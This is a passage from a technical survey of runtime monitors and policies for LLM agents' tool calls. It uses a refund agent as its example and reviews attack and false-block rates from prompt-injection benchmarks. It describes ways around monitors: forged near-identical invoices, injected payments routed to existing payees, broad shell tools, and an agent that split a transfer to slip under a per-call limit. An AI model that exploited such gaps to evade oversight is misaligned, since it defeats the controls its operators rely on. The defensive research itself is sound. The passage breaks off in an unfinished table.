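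It is also uncertain how much the learned layers add to the language model's judgement. On the generated tasks, the judge alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about the same as all three layers with XGBoost. With a simpler prompt, those rates fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The learned layers do save time. With XGBoost, only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, and the average delay per run falls from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. They also give an attacker fewer chances to influence the judge through the excerpts it reads.

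Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report the source of each argument, and a hijacked model could report a false one. Sequeira and colleagues reduce this risk by searching earlier results for the value, but a reworded value may not match. They varied the wording of the planted instructions and found little difference in detection. They did not test attackers who deliberately imitate the learned patterns, and they acknowledge that such attacks could succeed. For example, the judge is unlikely to detect a forged invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number. Replaying recordings also cannot show whether an agent would find another way to finish its task after being wrongly blocked.

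### Contaminated recordings and changed tools

All three systems rely on the people collecting the runs to recognise which ones are benign. If the refund agent's training data includes a recording of L, R, E, even the policy with full contexts will permit unapproved refunds. Bad recordings can occur without an attack. Abaev and colleagues found that when a smaller model ran the agents, its planning errors entered the recordings and produced worse policies.

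They suggest leaving out rare behaviour, using a minimum frequency or manual review. A minimum frequency is risky with few recorded runs. In the three refund runs, the step from L to R that permits unapproved refunds occurs once, but so does the step from A to R in the ordinary refund. If the graph kept only steps that occurred at least twice, no path would lead to a refund. A minimum frequency also doesn't remove a mistake that the agent makes regularly.

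Contamination affects Agent-Sentry's rules differently. A combination of warnings blocks a call only if that combination never occurred in a benign run. One attack mislabelled as benign can therefore turn a blocking rule into a warning, and similar calls then go to the later layers instead of being refused immediately.

Changes to the agent cause problems even if the recordings were clean. Suppose the company adds a fraud check between approval and refund. The next-call graph has no step from A to the new tool, so the monitor blocks the safer procedure and still permits the old one without the check. If the company instead changes the refund tool so that it also emails the customer, the names and order of the calls stay the same, so the monitor permits the run even though the customer now gets two emails. A new language model can also change the usual order of calls even if the tools stay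 the same.

Abaev and colleagues propose updating the policies with new recordings, as do Sequeira and colleagues. But a monitor that blocks unfamiliar sequences also stops the agent from completing the runs needed to add those sequences to the policy. The company has to either set the monitor to only raise alerts for a time, or have someone review the refused calls and decide which to permit. An attack during the alert-only period would succeed and, if nobody recognised it, become part of the new policy.

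## Unforeseen sequences: what each form admits and what it blocks

With five tools, the refund agent can make 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four calls. The declarative policy lets 353 of them run, and 271 of those satisfy both rules if the agent stops after the fourth call. The sequence allowlist L⁺ · A · R · E lets 4 run and accepts 1 as complete. Neither policy's author thought about most of these sequences, so whether they run depends on each policy's default.

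### Counting the four-call sequences

The declarative counts come from the transition table of the refund policy's automaton. Each coefficient below is the number of tools that lead from one state to another. If a, b and c are the numbers of sequences that have reached q0 (no approval yet), q1 (approved, no email owed) and q2 (email owed), one more call changes them as follows:

a′ = 3a,  b′ = a + 4b + c,  c′ = b + 4c

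| Calls made | q0 | q1 | q2 | Running (q0 + q1 + q2) | Complete (q0 + q1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 38 | 11 | 76 | 65 |
| 4 | 81 | 190 | 82 | 353 | 271 |

The other 272 sequences all contain a refund before any approval. The four sequences that run under the allowlist are L, L, L, L; L, L, L, A; L, L, A, R; and L, A, R, E, which is the only complete one.

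The difference grows with sequence length. For n calls, the declarative policy permits (5ⁿ + 3ⁿ)/2 sequences. This approaches half of the total as n grows, because the policy depends on whether A or R comes first, and each comes first equally often across all possible sequences. At ten calls, the declarative policy permits 4,912,337 of 9,765,625 sequences, while the allowlist still permits four.

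These numbers count the sequences each policy permits and don't measure harm. Of the 353 sequences, 256 contain no refund, so the worst outcome is an unwanted email, a needless approval or a case closed too early. The allowlist blocks 254 of these 256, including every way of answering a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is. Of the 97 sequences with a refund, 16 contain more than one, and in 15 of those the agent sends a repeat refund without a new approval. Permitting these 15 is the declarative policy's most expensive mistake.

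### Three traces

| Trace | Declarative policy | Sequence allowlist | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, R, E | Permits | Refuses the first call | No second refund without a new approval |
| L, A, L, R, E | Permits | Refuses the third call | Permit |
| L, A, R, E, with a refund for the wrong order | Permits | Permits | Refuse the refund |

In the first trace, one approval covers two refunds. The allowlist rejects the trace at the opening approval because no lookup came before it, not because of the duplicate refund. It would also stop L, A, R, R, E at the second refund, even if its author never thought about duplicates.

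The declarative policy needs the stricter rule that an approval must have occurred since the last refund. This rule removes the 15 sequences that repeat a refund without a new approval, leaving 338 that run. Only one of the 15 (A, R, R, E) was complete, so the number of complete sequences falls from 271 to 270.

The stricter rule also makes it harder to retry a failed refund. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. In this system, a customer's confirmation covers only one attempt at a change, so the agent has to ask again if the attempt fails. The paper applies the rules to recorded runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rules would have refused five of the six calls to one tool, mainly because the confirmation was already used up.

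In the second trace, the agent checks the order again after the approval. The customer may have cancelled the return in the meantime, so the check is sensible. The allowlist refuses it and leaves the refund as the only permitted call, which pushes the agent towards sending money on old information. A shuffle fixes this:

L · (L* ∥ (A · R · E))

After the first lookup, the agent may make further lookups at any point, but it must make the other three calls in order. The number of permitted four-call sequences rises from 4 to 8, and none of the new ones contains an unapproved refund. The next-call graph learned from recorded runs handled the same trace worse, because accepting the second lookup also made it allow a refund without approval.

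In the third trace, the agent obtains approval for order 17 and refunds order 18. Both authors foresaw this sequence of tools, so neither default helps. A policy in either form has to compare the order numbers.

### Seven kinds of gap

The three traces are examples of more general gaps. Most of these gaps are more common in one form than in the other, although an allowlist can also accept a sham approval and a declarative policy can also permit endless lookups.

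| Gap | Mainly a problem for | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent action that no rule names | Declarative rules | A new tool gives store credit without approval |
| A precondition met only in form | Declarative rules | An approval exists, but nobody considered this refund |
| An effect split across calls, sessions or agents | Declarative rules | Two agents each send a refund within the limit |
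| Harmful arguments or content on a permitted path | Allowlists | The email gives the customer false information |
| A loop without a limit | Allowlists | The agent looks up thousands of orders |
| A broad tool | Allowlists | The lookup tool accepts any database query |
| An event or fact that the monitor never sees | Both | The agent promises a refund in a chat message |

### Gaps in declarative rules

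**Equivalent actions.** The approval rule restricts only R, so a new store-credit tool runs without approval until someone extends the rule. The allowlist blocks the new tool by default. Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules had the same gap as the approval rule and missed attacks that ended in calls outside their five classes.

One repair is to write the rule about an effect instead of a tool. Yu and colleagues had to do this for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where a rule about unknown recipients checked an argument called "recipient". Some of the tools it covered had no such argument, so the rule never applied to them. The repaired rule requires the user to have named every target of a call, whatever the argument is called. With this rule, the agent carried out none of the 105 attacks, down from 15, but it completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. In many legitimate tasks, the agent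 finds the target by reading something, and the broader rule blocks those tasks too.

The other repair is to refuse any call that no rule permits. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does this with policies written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. As in Dogwood, a call needs at least one permit, a matching prohibition overrides every permit, and rules can refer to past events. LEANGUARD adds requirements, and a call must meet every one that applies to it.

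The fewer actions a policy permits, the more ordinary tasks it can block. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in sessions that could read the customer's records but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion stayed the same in the telecom tasks, which need no changes. On τ²-bench, where the policies permitted the changes that customers ask for, completion went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that was not significant.

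**Preconditions met only in form.** A precedence rule for refunds checks only that an approval event occurred, so it can be satisfied even if nobody considered the refund. Yu and colleagues' rule for banking allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. Across 288 combinations of task and attack, it blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of them the agent sent the injected payment to an existing payee instead, which satisfied the rule. An attacker may also be able to create the evidence that a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line made a payee or recipient count as known in 94% to 99% of the runs they had flagged, until they accepted only answers to the agent's own lookups as evidence.

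The fix is to take evidence from a source the agent cannot write to and tie it to one action. In LEANGUARD, the customer confirms the exact proposed call outside the conversation with the model. The confirmation works once, and only while the relevant records remain unchanged. The system also records a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while the first attempt is pending, for example by issuing two simultaneous refunds on the same approval.

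Customers then have to answer more questions, and some legitimate actions lack the required evidence. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. The account number appears only in that file, so Yu and colleagues' rule blocks the real payment as well as the attacker's.

An agent can get around a limit on each call by splitting an action across several calls. In an example from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to transfer $2,000 under a limit of $1,000 per transaction, so it made two $1,000 transfers. A rule that caps the total transferred would stop this within one session, but a second session or agent may start with no record of the earlier transfers.

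*NEXUS* (2026), another monitor for agents, was tested on 120 sessions in which the danger built up over several turns. It missed every critical turn when it judged each turn separately, but caught all of them when it had a record of the session. The record can also hinder harmless work. After refusing three attempts to delete a file, the monitor required confirmation for an ordinary read.

To cover several agents, a system must keep the history outside all of them. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) does this for groups of agents on different machines, so a record that one agent touched sensitive data still applies when another agent handles that data. This feature was tested on only three chains, with 14 stages in total. Palumbo and colleagues get a similar result by extending their dependency graph across agents. In both designs, every monitor depends on a shared service that must respond before a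 call can run, and on identities that an agent cannot change to escape its history.

### Gaps in sequence allowlists

An agent can make only permitted tool calls, in the permitted order, and still write something false in an email. Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies still permitted were of this kind. Conditions on a call's arguments catch some of them, but may also refuse a correct value that the policy writer did not predict. A language model can check the text itself, but each check takes time, and the text may contain instructions aimed at that model.

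The plus in L⁺ is a loop that lets the agent look up one order or every order in the database. The count of permitted four-call sequences doesn't show this, because L, L, L, L is only one of the four. The specification's author can set a limit, such as three lookups before the approval, but then the agent can't look up every order for a customer with four open. The limit in Sapien's inbox example caused the same problem when two searches for Bob left none for the invoice.

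When a call would exceed a limit on a total, a smaller call can sometimes replace it instead of the request being refused. Sankar and colleagues' software searches for a nearby call and proves that the policy permits it. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can return 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by an argument's value. The system does not yet use this search while an agent is running. For refunds, a smaller amount would often be wrong, since a customer who is owed 70 should not receive 40.

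The rule "lookup, then approve" restricts the agent if the lookup tool can only return one order. If the tool accepts any database query, the agent could use it to change records and still match the permitted sequence. The company can replace it with narrower tools, which take work to build and maintain, or refuse tools whose effects the monitor cannot predict. On DTap, such tools, including general shell commands, accounted for 13% of the calls that LEANGUARD stopped during attacks. Refusing them may be acceptable for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent needs shell access.

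### Events and facts that the monitor never sees

Many monitors act only before calls that change data. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that a written policy usually covers more than this, including what the agent tells the user, and that an event outside the monitored class can take effect without any check. For example, the refund agent might tell a customer that the money is on its way when the refund has not been approved. Checking every message would cover this case, but rules or another model would have to judge ordinary language before each reply.

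A monitor can observe every call and still lack the fact that determines whether a call is allowed. Suppose a court has frozen a customer's account, and only the legal department's system records it. A refund to that customer is forbidden even if the order number, approval and amount are all correct. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases like this, where the deciding facts are absent from everything the model reads. A filter that searched outgoing content for sensitive material found only 40% of the violations, although 96% of its alarms were correct. Putting the rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with large differences between models.

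The paper's remedy is to give the monitor access to the organisation's own records. Someone then has to connect the monitor to those records and keep the data current, and the monitor becomes another place that holds sensitive information.

Yu and colleagues note that a missing fact blocks a call under a precondition but silently allows it under a prohibition. If the legal department's system is offline, "refund only if the account is clear" stops the refund, while "no refund if the account is frozen" lets it through. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error instead of as "false", so it refuses the call in both cases, and such an outage would stop all refunds. LEANGUARD's proof that no forbidden call can run assumes that the records are accurate and that every call with consequences passes through the monitor.

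### What ordering adds on AgentDojo

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures tool lists, argument limits and ordering separately. Before each task, GPT-5.2 reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes an "intent graph". Each node is a goal, with the tools it may use and any conditions on their arguments. An edge from one goal to another means the first must be satisfied before the second can start. The graph therefore combines a closed set of tools with precedence rules between goals, and it permits more orders than a single fixed sequence.

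Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in about 6 microseconds. Shavit used the same graphs for four policies: a tool allowlist alone, the allowlist with argument limits, the allowlist with ordering, and a full audit with both. He applied them to recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks not used in the design, and averaged the results over three graphs per task. An attack counts as successful if it worked on the unprotected agent and the policy would not have flagged its first malicious call.

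| Policy | Successful attacks | Benign tasks with a flagged call | Benign tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Ordering | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Both | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The allowlist provides most of the protection. Adding ordering to it lowers attack success by 2.1 percentage points and raises the share of benign tasks flagged by 12.3 points, or about 6 points for each point of reduction in attack success. Adding argument limits instead lowers attack success by 4.7 points and raises the share flagged by 16.7, a ratio of about 3.6. Both ratios are lower when the other constraint is already in place, but the ratio for ordering is still higher, at about 3.4 compared with about 2.5 for argument limits.

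The audit blocks an out-of-order call but only flags a wrong argument, so argument limits appear to cause no disruption in the last column. The attack figures assume that flagged calls do not run, so a company that wants the 5.5% must stop those calls or send them to a reviewer. The column for flagged tasks is therefore the fairer measure of disruption.

Most of the problems with ordering conditions come from wrong guesses about how the agent will work. On the tasks Shavit used for development, unmet ordering conditions caused 26 of the 35 flags on benign calls, because the model had predicted one order from the user's request and the agent sensibly worked in another. The second lookup in L, A, L, R, E is an example of this problem. These flags are weaker evidence against a rule like "no refund before an approval", which comes from the company's policy rather than a prediction. AgentDojo's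 attacks also mostly add a call that the task does not need, so a list of tools catches them without any information about order.

Shavit classified 44 of the 69 tools as reading only the user's own data and exempted them from the check. With both kinds of limit, this reduced the share of benign tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2%. The share of attacks that reached their harmful step stayed at 2.0%, because that step was nearly always a change or an outgoing message. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out in the address it requests, and exempting it as well raised the share of attacks reaching that step to 5.8%.

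The combination that interfered with the fewest benign tasks limited arguments, exempted lookups and ignored order. It blocked a call in 8.8% of benign tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached their harmful step. Shavit also had a second model review flagged calls without seeing any tool results. In the design that limited both order and arguments, with no exemption for lookups, the second model cleared 23 of 73 flagged benign calls and 1 of 238 flagged malicious ones, taking a median of 3.6 seconds per call.

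These results all come from replaying runs of one older model, so they don't show how an agent would react to a refusal. Shavit also tried a live test with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but the model ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so the policies had no attacks to prevent. AgentDojo includes a simple defence in which a language model selects the relevant tools before the task starts. In earlier live runs with GPT-4o, this defence cut attack success to 6.5% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed.

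### Labels that combine along a chain

An author can avoid listing either sequences or forbidden orderings by labelling each tool and calculating a decision for any combination. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, propose this for agents with many tools. (This is Chris Schneider of Microsoft, not the Schneider who studied enforceable policies.) Their labels combine by taking the strictest value of each part:

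| Part of the label | Value for the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest of any tool |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has it |
| Permitted parts of the network | Only those that every tool permits |
| Security controls | The strictest setting of any tool |
| Maximum length of the session | The shortest of any tool |

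The agent declares its tools at the start of a session, and the system refuses the session if the combined label contains a conflict. For example, no chain may combine Confidential data with a tool that sends data out. In the default "clearance" mode, every tool must also have a label as high as the most sensitive one in the chain. The alternative "taint" mode drops this condition. During the session, the system records the most sensitive data the agent has actually read and ends the session if an outgoing call would break a ban.

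Someone who adds a tool only has to label it, and the policy then determines whether each chain that includes the tool is allowed. This partly solves the problem of equivalent actions. A new messaging tool labeled "outbound" is immediately subject to the same restrictions as email, whereas a declarative rule that named only send_email would not cover it.

Schneider and colleagues applied the method to a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 different labels. In clearance mode, it refuses 95 of the 120 possible pairs of labels (79.2%) and 535 of the 560 triples (95.5%). In taint mode, it refuses 51 pairs (42.5%) and 339 triples (60.5%). These percentages are a poor guide to the rate of false blocks, because no agent attempted any tasks and many of the combinations may be useless in practice.

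The refund agent shows the drawback better. Suppose lookup, approve and refund all have the catalogue's label for database queries, which is Confidential and internal. Email has the catalogue's email label, which is Internal and outbound.

| Calls | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| L, A, R | Permits | Permits |
| R, A | Permits | Permits |
| L, A, R, E | Refuses | Refuses |

The system refuses the sequence the company most wants because that sequence combines customer records with a tool that sends data out. Marking the records as Internal does not help, since the email label in this catalogue conflicts with all 15 other labels in both modes. The email label combines Internal data and outgoing messages with a control that forbids using the two together. Read literally, the same check would refuse the email tool on its own, although Schneider and colleagues treat tools with the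 same label as always compatible.

One suggestion is to divide a long workflow into shorter chains and check each one separately. The company could handle the lookup, approval and refund in one session and send the email in another. But the email needs the customer's name and the amount. If the second session inherits the sensitivity of that data, the system blocks the email again. If the second session starts afresh, the system can no longer track where the data came from.

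The table also shows that the check at the start cannot enforce the approval rule. Taking a maximum gives the same result in any order, so the sequences A, R and R, A get the same decision. The checks during the run cannot fix this either, because each call can only tighten the restrictions. If N(t) is the set of calls permitted after trace t, then N(t · c) is always contained in N(t). A policy that only tightens therefore cannot make one call unlock another, but the approval rule requires R to be absent from N at the start and present after A.

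Tracking data during the run usefully distinguishes an outgoing message sent before a confidential read from one sent after it. In the paper's first demonstration, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack without interruption. According to the published labels, however, the file and database tools are Confidential and Slack is outbound, so the check at the start would have refused this session in either mode. It would also have refused the second demonstration, in which the system stops an upload after the agent has queried salaries. Unless the check at the start were more lenient, the more precise tracking during the run would rarely matter.

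Broad tools are a problem for labels too. The catalogue labels its shell tool internal-only, although an ordinary shell can open network connections. Unless something else blocks network access, a single shell command could read a confidential file and send it out, and the monitor would detect only one call to a tool labelled internal-only.

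## Expressive power, errors in policies, and combined policies

The two refund policies treat unforeseen sequences in opposite ways, but an author can write either policy in the other's notation. The form mostly affects the policy's length, the mistakes its author is likely to make, and how easily a reviewer can find them. An author can also use both forms in one policy.

### What each notation can express

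A set of traces is "regular" if some regular expression describes it or, equivalently, if some finite automaton accepts exactly those traces. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* explains that LTLf can define only some of these sets, namely the "star-free" ones, which an author can build from single calls using choice, sequence and "every trace except", without the star for repetition. A set written with the star can still be star-free. For example, the set of traces without a refund can be written as (L + A + E + C)\*, but it is also every trace except those that contain an R.

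Both refund policies are star-free. In LTLf, the allowlist L⁺ · A · R · E becomes five rules:

- L (the first call is a lookup)
- G(L → X(L ∨ A)) (another lookup or an approval follows each lookup)
- G(A → X R) (a refund follows each approval)
- G(R → X E) (an email follows each refund)
- G(E → ¬X true) (nothing follows an email)

The declarative policy also has a regular expression:

(L + E + C)\* · (1 + A · (L + A + E + C + R · (L + A + R + C)\* · E)\*)

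Before the first approval, this expression permits any call except a refund. After that approval, it also permits refunds, but an email must eventually follow each one. The expression is correct, but a reviewer would have trouble recognising the two short rules in it.

"The trace has an even number of calls" is regular but not star-free. A two-state automaton can check this property, but no LTLf formula can express it. Once a run of identical calls exceeds a limit set by the formula's nested operators, adding another identical call doesn't change whether the formula holds. This kind of rule could matter if one tool both froze and unfroze an account, depending on the account's current state. Leaving the account in its original state would then require an even number of calls to that tool. LTLf would be enough if freezing and unfreezing were separate tools.

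LDLf, an extension of LTLf, can define every regular set. It adds the form ⟨ρ⟩φ, which is true if some stretch of the trace starting at the current position matches the regular expression ρ and φ is true where that stretch ends. The even-number rule is ⟨(true; true)\*⟩end, in which "true" matches any call and the semicolon means "followed by". Any sequence allowlist ρ becomes ⟨ρ⟩end, so a policy author can join it to ordering rules with "and" and compile everything into one automaton. Ordinary regular expressions have no "and" or "not", and with these added, automatic reasoning takes far more computation. Reasoning in LDLf has the same worst-case complexity as in LTLf.

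*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* uses LDLf for the rule that a person needs a new permission for each entry, but that rule is star-free, so LTLf can express it too.

Some useful rules cannot be expressed in either logic. For example, checking that there are never more refunds than approvals requires a count that can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can do it.

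### Five calls in any order

Suppose the agent must make each of its five calls exactly once, in any order. The declarative form needs one rule per call. The rule for the refund is F R ∧ G(R → ¬X F R), which requires at least one refund and forbids a second. An imperative policy that lists the permitted sequences needs 120 of them, which takes 600 letters, or 325 if shared beginnings are written only once. With Sapien's shuffle operator, the whole policy is L ∥ A ∥ R ∥ E ∥ C.

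An automaton for this policy has to track which calls the agent has already made. Five calls have 2⁵ = 32 possible subsets, so the automaton needs 32 live states, plus a dead state for repeated calls.

| Calls | Rules | Permitted sequences | Live states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 120 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |

The rules and the shuffle expression make the policy shorter, but they don't make the automaton smaller, because the smallest deterministic automaton for a set of traces doesn't depend on the notation. A monitor can avoid building that automaton by keeping a separate record for each call, but it may then miss conflicts between rules.

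For a fixed route, the imperative form is shorter. The allowlist L⁺ · A · R · E has four letters and a plus sign, while the declarative version needs the five temporal rules above. Each form is concise for policies that suit its default, so a policy that gets very long may be written in the wrong form.

### Mistakes in temporal formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. After a first round to develop the questions, the team asked students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short statements both ways between English and LTL.

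| Group | Wrong formulas for an English statement | Wrong English for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas, as policy authors must, was harder than reading them. The most common mistake was to leave out "always". About half of the first student group misread "until" as "weak until", which would lead a policy author to write ¬R U A for the approval rule.

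*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested LTLf itself. Two groups of students on a course that uses LTLf got 21% and 25% of the formulas wrong, and people at a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong. The symposium participants had little time and each answered a random subset of the questions, so their result does not show that experts are worse than students. But it does show that experience with the logic is not enough to prevent mistakes.

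Here are three mistakes from these studies, rewritten for the refund agent:

| Intended rule | Mistaken formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No refund after the case is closed | C → ¬F R | Applies only if closing is the first call, so L, C, R passes |
| No refund before an approval | G(¬R) U A | Allows refunds only if the first call is an approval, so L, A, R fails |
| Exactly one refund | F(R ∧ X G ¬R) | Accepts A, R, R, E and rejects A, R |

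The last formula restricts the calls after some refund but not the calls before it. Fourteen people made this mistake in the finite-trace study. In a refund policy, it would permit duplicate payments and reject a run that ended with a single refund.

The questions in both studies were about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and participants could not test their formulas as they normally would at work. A company's error rate could be lower with good tools or higher with realistic policies. Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools should show authors example traces that a formula accepts, which would expose all three mistakes in the table. They have also started building an online tutor from their catalogue of misconceptions. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two readings of "x until y", one of which requires x to become false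 when y becomes true. The English phrase can have either meaning, but the formula x U y has only the weaker one.

### Which form is easier to understand

According to the research on programmers that Fahland and colleagues drew on, imperative programs make it easier to see what happens next, while declarative programs make it easier to see the circumstances in which something happens. A reviewer of the refund policy needs both kinds of information. The reviewer can easily tell from the allowlist what the agent can do after an approval, and from the approval rule whether a refund can ever happen without one.

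Pichler, Weber and colleagues tested this in an experiment, reported in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*. Participants understood the imperative models better, even on questions that should have favoured declarative ones. Familiarity may explain part of this, since most people encounter flowcharts long before constraint models. Interactions between rules may be another reason. The thesis summarised in researchportal.be's *Studies on declarative process modeling and its relation to procedural techniques* identifies complex constraints and their interactions as the main drawback of declarative languages. Two rules that are clear separately can together forbid something that neither mentions, as the refund agent's email and closing rules did.

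These studies tested whether people understood diagrams of office work, but not whether they could find a dangerous omission in a security policy. A reader who understands every step in an allowlist may still not notice that it sets no limit on lookups.

### Skill files and state machines

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) compares a "declarative" agent with an "imperative" one, but the terms refer to ways of guiding the model. The declarative agent has three skill files in its prompt, which describe procedures in ordinary language, and the model can ignore them. The imperative agent is a state machine that moves through phases such as verification, planning and execution, and gives the model different instructions and tools in each. Neither agent has a monitor that checks every call against a policy on call sequences.

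They tested both agents, and one with no added guidance, on 97 banking tasks with five models. In one condition the prompt contained all the documents needed for the task, and in the other the agent had to search for them. With the documents supplied, the state machine significantly lowered task success for four of the five models. The skill files made no overall difference. Across both conditions, only the agent with skill files succeeded in 73 cases, and only the agent without them succeeded in 71. The skill files helped more when the agent had to search, where those counts were 37 and 22, than when the documents were supplied, where they were 36 and 49.

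The skill files also made some agents follow the procedure more closely. With the documents supplied, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed data before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of tasks. Skill files reduced this share to 15.6% and the state machine to 11.7%. However, its task success fell from 25.0% to 15.6% with skill files and to 5.3% with the state machine.

The state machine did not eliminate these violations because it checked the customer's verification only when choosing the next phase. If it put the agent in the wrong phase, the agent could change data without verification. Lim and colleagues therefore built a fourth agent, with no phases and one fixed rule that no tool may change data before a successful verification call. The agent could use all other tools freely. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied:

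| Agent | Tasks with an unverified change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Rule on each changing call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

This last agent's policy is declarative in the process modellers' sense, because it has one precedence rule and allows everything else. The design guarantees that none of the agent's 467 changing calls came before verification, so the more useful finding is that task success did not fall, although the cost more than doubled. The test used one model and one run per task, and even the agent without guidance rarely broke the rule.

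### Checks before deployment

A program can find some mistakes before the agent runs by searching the policy's automaton:

- If no path leads from the start to an accepting state, the rules contradict each other and no trace can satisfy them.
- If no permitted trace contains the call that triggers a rule, the rule never applies.
- If no permitted trace contains a certain call, the agent can never use that tool.

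The first check finds only the most obvious contradictions. Suppose one team's rule allows refunds only after the case is closed, and another team's rule forbids refunds after closing. The empty trace satisfies both rules, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but no permitted trace contains a refund, which the third check reports. The second check also reports that the email rule can never be triggered.

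A single rule can have the same effect. Someone who wants the agent to check the order and retry after a failed refund might write G(R → X(L ∧ X R)). This requires another refund two calls after every refund, including the last, so no finite trace can contain a refund. In the finite-trace study by Greenman and colleagues, seven answers missed this problem in a formula of the same shape. The third check would also show that the original allowlist never permits C, so the allowlist's author would have to decide whether the agent should be able to close cases.

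*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor with a checker of this kind. An agent needs a short-lived signed token for each action. A policy may require the agent to hold a token for another action first, or forbid it from holding certain tokens together. Before deployment, the checker determines which pairs of permissions the agent can hold at once and whether each workflow the policy's author listed is possible. It also looks for combinations of permissions that would let the agent read sensitive data and send messages outside.

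In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden. It also found that the agent could never use delete_customer, because the rules on required and forbidden tokens conflicted. The same conflict could arise in the refund policy if a refund required an approval token but a separation-of-duties rule forbade holding it together with the refund token. At run time, this would look like ordinary refusals, and the company might blame the model.

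The analyser's result depends on what a token represents. A token for the approval tool shows that the agent was allowed to request approval, not that anyone granted it. Tokens can also expire after 30 seconds. If an expired token no longer counts as held, an agent could read sensitive data, wait, and then get permission to send a message while the data is still in its context.

On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Ordinary task completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy did not restrict or data fields that it did not mark as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggest extending the analyser to flag such gaps.

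The author needs example traces that should pass or fail to check whether the rules match the company's intentions, because checking the rules against each other cannot establish this. Anand and colleagues automate this step in MENTOR. One language model translates the manual into rules, and a second writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary software runs the rules on the traces and returns any disagreements with the labels. The first model can then revise its rules or contest a label, and a third model settles disputes by consulting the manual. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement at the end does not prove that the rules capture the manual. The first two models could misread the same sentence, so a person should still supply some of the traces.

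### A combined refund policy

A combined policy for the refund agent could restrict the sequence of changing calls, leave lookups free, and add ordering rules that cover both. Approve, refund, email and close count as changing calls because each has an effect outside the agent. The allowlist is

L\* ∥ (1 + (E + A · E + A · R · E)⁺ · (C + 1))

The first part permits lookups at any point. The second permits either no changing calls or one or more rounds, each ending in an email. After the last round, the agent may close the case. A round can be an email alone, an approval request followed by an email, or an approval, a refund and an email.

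Three rules apply to the whole trace:

1. The agent may request approval for an order only after looking up that order.
2. The agent may refund an order only if a person has approved at least that amount for the same order in the past 24 hours, and the agent has not attempted to refund the order since.
3. The agent may finish only when its trace is complete under the allowlist.

Permit and forbid rules like Dogwood's could express much of the second rule, but the third needs a harness that lets the monitor reject the model's completion signal.

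The policy passes the checks for unreachable tools and conflicting rules. The trace L, A, R, E, C contains all five tools and satisfies every rule if the approval and refund match. The agent cannot get stuck, because after an approval request or a refund it can always complete the round with an email.

Assuming that every approval is granted and all calls concern one order, the combined policy permits these numbers of four-call sequences:

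| Policy | Sequences that run | Complete sequences | Running sequences with a refund |
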